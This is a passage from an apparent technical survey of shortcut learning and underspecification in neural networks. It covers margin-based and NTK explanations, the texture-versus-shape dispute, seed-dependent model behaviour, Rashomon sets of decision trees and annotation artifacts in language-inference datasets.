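| Coat or dress (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character, with a white patch for one class (1.1) | 68.78% |

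Every network scored above 98% on new images that still contained the cue, so an i.i.d. test would not have distinguished the harmless correlations from the harmful ones. The networks ignored the cue when it was harder than the intended feature and relied on it when it was easier. The last result is much less certain than the others because its standard deviation over four runs was 20 percentage points.

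Murali and colleagues note that how difficult a cue is to learn also depends on the network. As in the stars and moons example, a cue based on position is harmless if the network discards position.

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns an easy cue first, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that it doesn't explain why the network fails to switch to a better cue later. This failure is hardest to explain when the intended feature predicts every training label, because the network could then reach zero training error without using the shortcut.

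### Why the widest margin can favour a shortcut

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, also called log-loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output and m is the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear model, f(x) = w·x, classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further, so gradient descent keeps updating them.

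The examples with the smallest margins increasingly determine how the weights change. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much loss as one with a margin of 10, so further training mainly raises the smallest margins. The weights gradually turn towards the maximum-margin separator, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. This separator is also the shortest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

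A small example shows why the size of a feature matters. Suppose that the intended feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut also agrees with the label throughout the training data, but it is ten times as large, +10 or −10. The shortest weights that satisfy 10w_s + w_c ≥ 1 are

w_s = 10/101 ≈ 0.099 and w_c = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

The shortcut contributes 10 × 0.099 = 0.99 to the margin and the intended feature only 0.01. If the shortcut's sign flips at test time, the margin becomes −0.99 + 0.01 = −0.98 and the model misclassifies the example. Using only the intended feature would require w_c = 1, making the weight vector about ten times as long. Gradient descent reaches the shorter solution directly because, when the weights start at zero, every training example increases the shortcut's weight ten times as fast as the intended feature's.

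In this example, the training data contain no evidence against the shortcut. If we add one counterexample, in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, the weights must also satisfy −10w_s + w_c ≥ 1. The shortest solution is then w_s = 0 and w_c = 1, so the model ignores the shortcut.

Real data have many other features, however, and a model can use them to memorize exceptions. Suppose the counterexample also has a chance detail of size 10 that points towards its label and appears in no other training example. With w_n as the weight on this detail, the two conditions are

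10w_s + w_c ≥ 1

−10w_s + w_c + 10w_n ≥ 1

The shortest solution is now w_s = 2/21, w_c = 1/21 and w_n = 4/21. On ordinary examples, the shortcut contributes 0.95 to the margin and the intended feature 0.05. The model gets the counterexample right only because the chance detail adds 1.90. A new counterexample without that detail would have a margin of −0.90. The model relies mostly on the shortcut, even though the intended feature is right about every training example and the shortcut is wrong about the counterexample, because using the shortcut and memorizing the chance detail takes weights less than a quarter as long as using the intended feature alone.

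Puli and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. Their examples had an intended feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large but matched the label only 90% of the time, and 298 random noise features. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its training loss was about one billionth, so stopping training too early doesn't explain the low test score.

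They also proved that this happens with high probability if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise features, and fewer than a tenth of the training examples contradict the shortcut. Memorizing works because the noise in one example is nearly unrelated to the noise in another. If d is the number of features, the margin that a model gains on the memorized examples grows in proportion to d, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with √d. This model had 300 parameters and 1,000 training examples, so it did not have the excess of parameters over examples that researchers often blame for shortcut learning.

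As a remedy, Puli and colleagues proposed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which encourages the model to give every example the same margin. In their linear task, when there are fewer features than examples, the model can give equal margins only by using the intended feature alone. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5% with four versions of this remedy. Many birds on misleading backgrounds were still misclassified, so excessive margins may not be the only cause of the errors.

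### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that maximizing the margin is only one of the causes. A training step on one example also changes a network's outputs on others. For example, a step that raises the "waterbird" score for a picture of a bird on a lake will probably raise it for other pictures with lakes. Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly training on each example affects the network's output on every other one.

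The kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the network learns independently of each other. Each eigenfunction assigns a value to every example, and the network learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster. A pattern shared by many examples, such as water in the background, tends to have a large eigenvalue because all of those examples reinforce it. Lim and colleagues found that when most of the training data contain a shortcut, the shortcut corresponds to the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

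For a very wide network trained with squared error, the share of the error that remains in a pattern after time t is

e^(−ηλt)

where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and η is the learning rate. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, the network still has 63% of the second pattern's error left when only 1% of the first's remains.

This would be a temporary problem if the slower patterns eventually caught up. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance can remain after training. They model the data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction has the size

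w = π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² the average variance within clusters. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. The common cluster therefore dominates mainly when examples within a cluster differ a lot, as photographs of birds do.

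Squared error penalizes an output for overshooting its target, so it doesn't push margins to grow without limit, but a network trained with it can still favour a shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that as one of the margin penalties tested by Puli and colleagues becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would produce, including any preference for the shortcut. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks trained with squared error also developed a shortcut bias.

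The theories reach different conclusions about linear networks. Hermann and colleagues, who also used the neural tangent kernel, proved that availability does not bias linear networks. In their analysis of a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the centre that determines its predictivity. An 85% predictive shortcut should therefore beat a 90% predictive intended feature once it is about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives only the direction of the preference, and the predicted bias could be tiny. Hermann and colleagues derived it by assuming that examples of the same class hardly vary. Lim and colleagues question this assumption, because the effect of cluster size in their own linear model disappears when the variance is very small. Puli and colleagues' biased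 linear model doesn't contradict the proof either, because they used a different loss and added noise.

Lim and colleagues also applied the kernel to real datasets. They define the availability of a labelling, such as "water background" or "land background", as how closely it lines up with the leading eigenfunctions. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels were more available to a ResNet-18 than the correct ones. However, they first had to find the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions by hand. They also warn that the measure may miss a shortcut if a stronger one dominates the label, which is a serious limitation when repairing a model with several shortcuts.

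### Where a shortcut sits in a network

If a shortcut were confined to one part of a network, developers might remove it by retraining that part. Tsoy and Konstantinov (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025) looked for such a part in four kinds of image network. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. The shortcuts were a digit blended faintly or strongly into the corner of a photograph, the background in Waterbirds, and a link between gender and hair colour in CelebA.

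In the photographs with a strongly visible digit, the shortcut raised ResNet-18's error rate on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Tsoy and Konstantinov took one block from a network trained on clean data and trained the other five around it on data with the shortcut. This removed at most 76% of the extra errors in any of the four networks. When they instead took the block from a network trained with the shortcut and trained the other five on clean data, at most 10% of the extra errors remained. No block caused the extra errors by itself, in this dataset or the others.

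When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept the earlier layers of a network trained with the shortcut and retrained only the final layer on clean data, between 67% and 88% of the extra errors disappeared, depending on the network and the shortcut. The earlier layers must therefore have kept much of the information about the intended feature. When only the final layer was trained on data with the shortcut, the shortcut did little harm in most cases, because the earlier layers had not learned to represent it clearly. They conclude that earlier layers mainly encode the shortcut, while later layers mainly stop using the intended feature.

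The layers that encode the shortcut vary. In DeiT, a small vision transformer, two early blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit, while a late block accounted for 59% of that of gender. A developer who wanted to repair a model by retraining particular layers would therefore have to choose them to suit both the network and the shortcut, which would be hard without knowing the shortcut.

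### The dispute over texture and shape

The researchers in the experiments above knew the cues because they had planted them or chosen datasets with a known correlation. With an ordinary collection of photographs, researchers have to work out which cue a network uses, and even a well-known answer can be wrong.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognized objects by their shapes, as many researchers believed. They used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an Indian elephant, with 64% confidence.

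Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. ResNet-50's figure rose to 81% when the researchers instead trained it on photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. So the network could learn to use shape, but classifying ordinary photographs required little use of it. A related network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

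The result became a standard example of a shortcut, and Hermann and colleagues cite it as one. But in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the design of the test made this result more likely. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outlines, so a network that chose "elephant" was not necessarily responding to texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The experiments with circles and squares suggest that this alone could make a network favour texture. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

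Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

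| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Breaking up local shapes hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

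This evidence has its own weaknesses. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and the filter leaves some texture behind, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose most of the test images from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which may have favoured images with particular cues. The findings conflict only partly with the original claim that texture mattered more than overall shape, because disrupting overall shape harmed the networks' performance only modestly in the new experiment too. Much of the dispute is about whether a small, distinctive piece of an object counts as texture or as shape.

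Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found more problems with the original test. Many of the images are hard to recognize. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People didn't agree much about the textures either, scoring 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The original score is also only a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

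Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images, with ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as strawberries. Each image contains only one kind of cue. They scored a network by how highly it ranked the correct label among all possible labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. They also criticize Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

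However, the new score is narrower than the old one because it measures only how well a network recognizes each cue by itself. A network could recognize both cues equally well but still follow texture when they disagree. The score may also depend on which categories the researchers chose.

The claim that ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture now looks doubtful, though no single test has settled what it relies on instead. A team that accepted the original claim might have worked to remove texture, then found that its network still failed on objects with unfamiliar parts. Researchers can therefore misidentify even a famous shortcut they have studied for years.

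### Predicting which known cue will win

With these results, a developer can often predict which of two known cues a network will follow. The developer would measure how often each cue indicates the right label and estimate how easy it is to extract, for example from its size in the image or its prediction depth. The network's design and the loss also affect the outcome. If the shortcut is much easier to extract than the intended feature, the network will probably use it, even if the intended feature is more reliable.

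The developer still has to supply the cues, because the formula of Hermann and colleagues compares two features already defined and the kernel measure requires a label for each candidate shortcut. Prediction depth comes closest to a warning about an unknown cue. Murali and colleagues found that a network may have learned a harmful shortcut when it classifies an unusual number of examples in its early layers. In their experiments, this sign appeared within two passes through the training data. But an easy feature can also be the intended one, and networks with the same test score may have learned different things, so someone has to look at the images to find out what a network has learned.

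## Equally accurate models that fail differently, and why data cannot tell them apart

Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings can get the same test score but learn different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures to this. It calls a training pipeline (the model's design, data and training procedure) underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test but behave differently under new conditions.

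Some shortcuts improve the i.i.d. score, so the best model for the training data has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the picture. Every well-trained copy of such a model should have the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, the copies differ, and a model without the shortcut could score just as well, but the pipeline doesn't select for it.

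### An epidemic with two possible futures

D'Amour and colleagues first demonstrate the problem in a standard model of an epidemic with only two unknown numbers:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people in a population of N, β is the transmission rate, and D is the average time an infected person stays infectious. D'Amour and colleagues generated an epidemic from these equations and estimated β and D from the early infections alone. The model had the right form, so only the estimates could be wrong.

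Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible. S is then close to N, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 day gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 20 days. Both fit the early curve. But the standard formula for the share of people infected at the peak,

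1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

gives about 3% in one case and 58% in the other.

In the experiment, forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Counting the early infections more accurately would not have helped. Epidemiologists instead use other evidence, such as studies of the virus in patients to help estimate D and surveys of people's contacts to help estimate β.

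### Copies that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with different seeds, confirmed that their i.i.d. scores were nearly equal, and gave them stress tests, which measure behaviour that an i.i.d. test does not. They describe three kinds. A stratified test compares subgroups, as worst-group accuracy does in Waterbirds. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as another hospital. A contrastive test edits an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, as in the experiment that swapped markers between X-rays.

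The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge collection of photographs. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

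| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted images. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence because accuracy hardly varied between copies. Two copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24% of ordinary photographs from the same classes. But each copy got about three-quarters of the ObjectNet images wrong, so they may often have disagreed only about which wrong answer to give.

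The language experiment measured one shortcut, the association of professions with gender. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times, with different seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. They then had each of the 100 models rate the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If gender had no effect on a model's ratings, the two would be equal on average. The correlation between the gap in ratings and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although they all did about equally well on the ordinary test.

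In a second task, the models identified whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. A finding such as "BERT relies on nine of these ten cues" therefore describes one trained copy of BERT, and another copy may rely on a different set.

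Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four camera types in the training data but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth.

The same problem occurs in more recent systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times with different random seeds, using 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The error rate on new LibriSpeech recordings varied by 0.04 percentage points across the six runs. On Common Voice, which contains recordings from volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst on Common Voice.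 All six runs started from identical weights, so the variation came from later random choices, probably mainly the order of the data.

When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups varied more from seed to seed. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not remove it. The experiment couldn't establish whether the extra variety or the extra volume was responsible for the reduction. A stress test can show that models follow different rules without identifying the rules, and this experiment did not identify the cues on which the six models differed.

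### A million rules that pass the same test

A simple count shows how much freedom the data can leave. Suppose that each input consists of five yes-or-no cues, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs, and that only 12 of them occur in the training distribution, each always with the same label. A complete rule needs an answer for all 32. The data determine 12 of the answers and leave two choices for each of the other 20. The number of rules that agree on everything seen is therefore

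2²⁰ = 1,048,576

All of these rules pass every i.i.d. test, however large, because the test contains only the same 12 inputs. Adding the label of one missing input would eliminate half of the rules, but another million examples of those 12 inputs would not eliminate any. With ten cues and the same proportion of inputs missing, the number of rules would have 193 digits.

Most of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would expect a network to learn, but several can be simple. Suppose the first cue is the intended feature, the label is "yes" exactly when that cue is present, and the second cue has the same value as the first in all 12 inputs. Then at least four simple rules fit the data: answer "yes" if the first cue is present, if the second is, if both are, or if either is. These rules give different answers only when one cue is present without the other, which never happens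 in training.

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of the fitting rules over others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias in a larger version of the same problem, with seven yes-or-no cues and therefore 128 possible inputs. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule each network followed. The probability of a rule f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

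P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) measures how far the rule's list of answers can be compressed, and a and b are constants. Even in a network whose bias they had deliberately weakened, the researchers estimated that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule.

The bias is useful. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ rules (about 18 billion billion) fitted the data, and picking one at random did no better than guessing on the other 64. The networks did much better when the correct rule was simple. Yet networks trained from 1,000 different sets of random weights arrived at many different rules. For the network with the stronger bias, the most common rule was usually simpler than the correct one.

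A preference for simplicity could therefore make almost all of the 1,048,576 rules in the five-cue example very unlikely and still leave the four simple ones plausible. It gives no reason to follow the first cue over the second if both are equally easy to extract, and it favours the second, which is the shortcut, if that one is easier.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, that had to judge whether strings of brackets were acceptable. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every unacceptable string failed both conditions, so counting brackets worked as well as checking their nesting. To find out which rule a network had learned, they tested it on strings that had equal numbers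 of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, but some consistently accepted reordered strings that others rejected. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others, so which rule counts as simple depends on the network.

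Some one-layer networks followed a third rule on the reordered strings, accepting any string that started with an opening bracket. This rule would have misclassified half of the unacceptable strings in training, and the networks did not use it there. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A search for rules that fit the training data would not have found it.

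Li and colleagues found that if parts of a network tracked nesting in ordinary strings, the network usually followed the nesting rule on the reordered ones. Looking inside a network could therefore help predict its behavior on reordered strings without testing it on them, but the researchers already knew which two rules to distinguish.

### Data that fit two causal explanations

The counting argument depends on missing inputs, but the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues shows that even a dataset with every combination of cues is not enough to identify which cue determines the label. In their example of coloured digits, all four combinations of matching and misleading cues occur, yet the pooled data are consistent with two causal explanations, one in which shape determines the label and another in which colour does.

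The explanations make opposite predictions about what happens when conditions change. Suppose that in new data the spurious cue matches the label only 10% of the time, while the stable one is as reliable as before. The two possible rules would then have these accuracies:

| Rule | Pooled training data | New data if shape is stable | New data if colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 10% |
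| Follow colour | 85% | 10% | 85% |

Lin and colleagues trained networks on both versions. ERM scored 14.5% on the new data when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was, as expected from a method that favours the more predictive cue. A method called learning from failures, which gives more weight to examples a simple model gets wrong, scored 21.2% and 74.2%. The data available to the two methods did not indicate which cue was stable.

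The theorem concerns the distribution itself, so even unlimited examples would not help. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) still treats this as the limit of what observation alone can achieve.

### What counts as outside information

Data from several environments, such as the two countries in the cow example, can supply the missing evidence if developers record which example came from where. Lin and colleagues penalize a model for using features whose relationship with the label differs between environments. Their method minimizes

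R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)]

where Φ is the set of features that the model extracts, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ωₖ is one fitted only to environment k. R is the average error over all the data, Rₖ is the error in environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is positive if a classifier fitted to one environment beats the shared one, which suggests that the relationship between the features and the label varies.

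If nobody recorded the environments, knowing when or where each example was collected may help reconstruct them. The method looks for the division of the data that makes the penalty largest and the features that make it smallest. Lin and colleagues prove that this works only if the extra information meets certain conditions.

Having more than one environment is not enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves for one class of models that the environments must be diverse enough. Its condition for recovering the stable features requires every possible spurious direction in the data to appear in some difference between environments.

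Researchers can also get information from an intervention, such as replacing the background of a photograph while leaving the bird alone, which creates a combination of bird and background that the training data lacked. But someone has to know that the edit preserves the correct label, and any guarantee of robustness covers only the kinds of edits tested.

Experts can also rule out some models directly. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Doctors expect that, all else equal, a higher cancer stage never improves a patient's chances. Two standard models trained on the same data violated this expectation in different ways. Vallon and colleagues surveyed doctors about which features should affect survival in only one direction, then constrained a model to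 match the answers. The constrained model performed as well as the unconstrained one.

We would expect that result from underspecification, since a more sensible model was available that was no less accurate. However, the constraints cover only relationships that doctors already know, and they require features with clear meanings. For example, a doctor can say which way cancer stage should affect survival but can't say this about a particular pixel.

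### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree is a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found every near-optimal tree for several real datasets. The collection of all near-optimal models is called a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

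They score a tree t by

error(t) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is a penalty that favours small trees. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best one. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, far too many to check individually.

The algorithm, TreeFARMS, avoids most of them by discarding unfinished trees. Suppose the best score is 0.20 and ε is 10%, so a tree qualifies if it scores no more than 0.22. An unfinished tree has five leaves, and each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01. If its finished leaves already misclassify 18% of the data, its score will be at least 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes. The algorithm can discard this tree and every tree that could grow from it. TreeFARMS also saves memory by grouping trees and subtrees that have the same score.

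On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random found only 488 distinct trees, and three other common approaches found about 20,000. Most of the trees from all four of these methods were not near-optimal. Xin and colleagues point out that without the full list, nobody could have known how little of it the sampling methods covered.

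With the full list of good trees, they could calculate each variable's model class reliance exactly. If the upper end of that range is close to zero, no good tree of that size depends much on the variable. For a given dataset, tolerance and limit on tree size, this gives something close to a complete list of possible shortcuts, which is otherwise unavailable. Someone still has to decide which variables are legitimate.

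The methods have improved quickly, although finding even the single best tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists the trees in order from the best, up to 100 times faster than before. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends the approach to features with many possible values, such as age. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) computes only approximate sets and can handle trees with up to seven questions in a row. On a dataset with 167 yes-or-no features, it took less than seven hours, while an earlier approximate method would have taken more than 150 days.

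Neural networks lack the properties that make this possible. A tree of limited size has a finite number of versions, whereas a network's weights can vary continuously. The number of errors in a finished leaf also stays the same whatever happens elsewhere in the tree. In a network, each weight can affect the answer to every input, and later layers can reverse what earlier ones do, so researchers can rarely prove that a network will be bad after setting only some of its weights. A tree's questions also refer to named columns in a table, whereas researchers with a full list of good networks would still have to work out which cues in the pixels each one used.

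Researchers therefore take samples. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and compared the good ones. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, producing variants of a single trained network by randomly switching off parts of it. Such samples can prove that good models with different behaviour exist, but the 488 trees from Monk2 show why a sample should not be treated as complete.

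Knowing how many near-optimal models there are isn't enough to tell how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of the data, but that these networks disagreed with each other more.

### Attempts to measure underspecification

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to turn underspecification into a number. They define its degree as a ratio of volumes,

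vol(H′) / vol(H)

where H contains every model of a given type and H′ is the largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but give different answers on o.o.d. data. The definition asks every pair of models in H′ to disagree on almost every o.o.d. input. Taken literally, this is too strict for yes-or-no tasks, because among any three models at least two must give the same answer to a given input.

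In practice, Teney and colleagues use a weaker condition. They train several models at once and penalize any two that respond to the same small changes in the input. If ∇f₁ and ∇f₂ are the directions in which a change to the input most increases each model's output, the penalty is

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂)

which is zero when the directions are at right angles. This alone produced models that each relied on one or a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps the models sensitive only to the kinds of variation found in natural images. The number of models that can satisfy both conditions and still fit the data indicates how underspecified the task is.

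Teney and colleagues tested their method on collages of four small pictures: two digits from different collections, a vehicle and an item of clothing. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label perfectly. An ordinary network used only the simpler digit, scoring 99.8% when that digit determined the correct answer and about 50% when any other picture did. Of eight models trained with the method, at least one learned to use the simpler digit, at least one the other digit, at least one the vehicle and at least one the clothing. After further training, the best model for each picture scored between 67% and 99.7%, close to the scores of networks trained specifically to use that picture.

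However, the method does not show that there are four cues. It worked well with 4 to 24 models, and using more models divided the pictures into finer features. The upper limit of about 24 came from an estimate of how many independent ways the images varied. A digit can count as one cue or as several strokes, depending on how finely someone chooses to divide it, so even a complete search would not produce a single natural count of shortcuts.

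Teney and colleagues also applied the method to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Ordinary training gave a score of 68.4% on images from a new hospital, while the best of 12 diverse models, after some refinement, scored 82.5%. They could not have identified that model from its score at the original hospitals. They chose it using labelled images from the new hospital, and calculated that 1% of those images would have been enough to make the choice. They left a thorough test of their measure of underspecification for future work.

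*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) applies a similar method to METABRIC, a collection of genetic data from breast cancer patients. The method produced three accurate models whose most important genes did not overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs. Someone who had compared only the ten runs might have concluded that the task required their genes. The paper suggests measuring underspecification by how quickly performance falls as the required number of alternative models increases, but it too leaves that idea untested.

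## Language inference and the attempt to list shortcuts automatically

Shortcuts are easier to search for in text than in photographs, where a cue can be any pattern of pixels. Text is already divided into words, which people can read and programs can count. Researchers have studied shortcuts especially closely in natural language inference, the task on which Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa. The model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

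### Clues left by the people who wrote the data

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference. Each worker received a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the hypothesis, so it could not do the task as intended. It still scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

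The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise quickly, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the person in the picture was sleeping. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a reason or a purpose. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". "Outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

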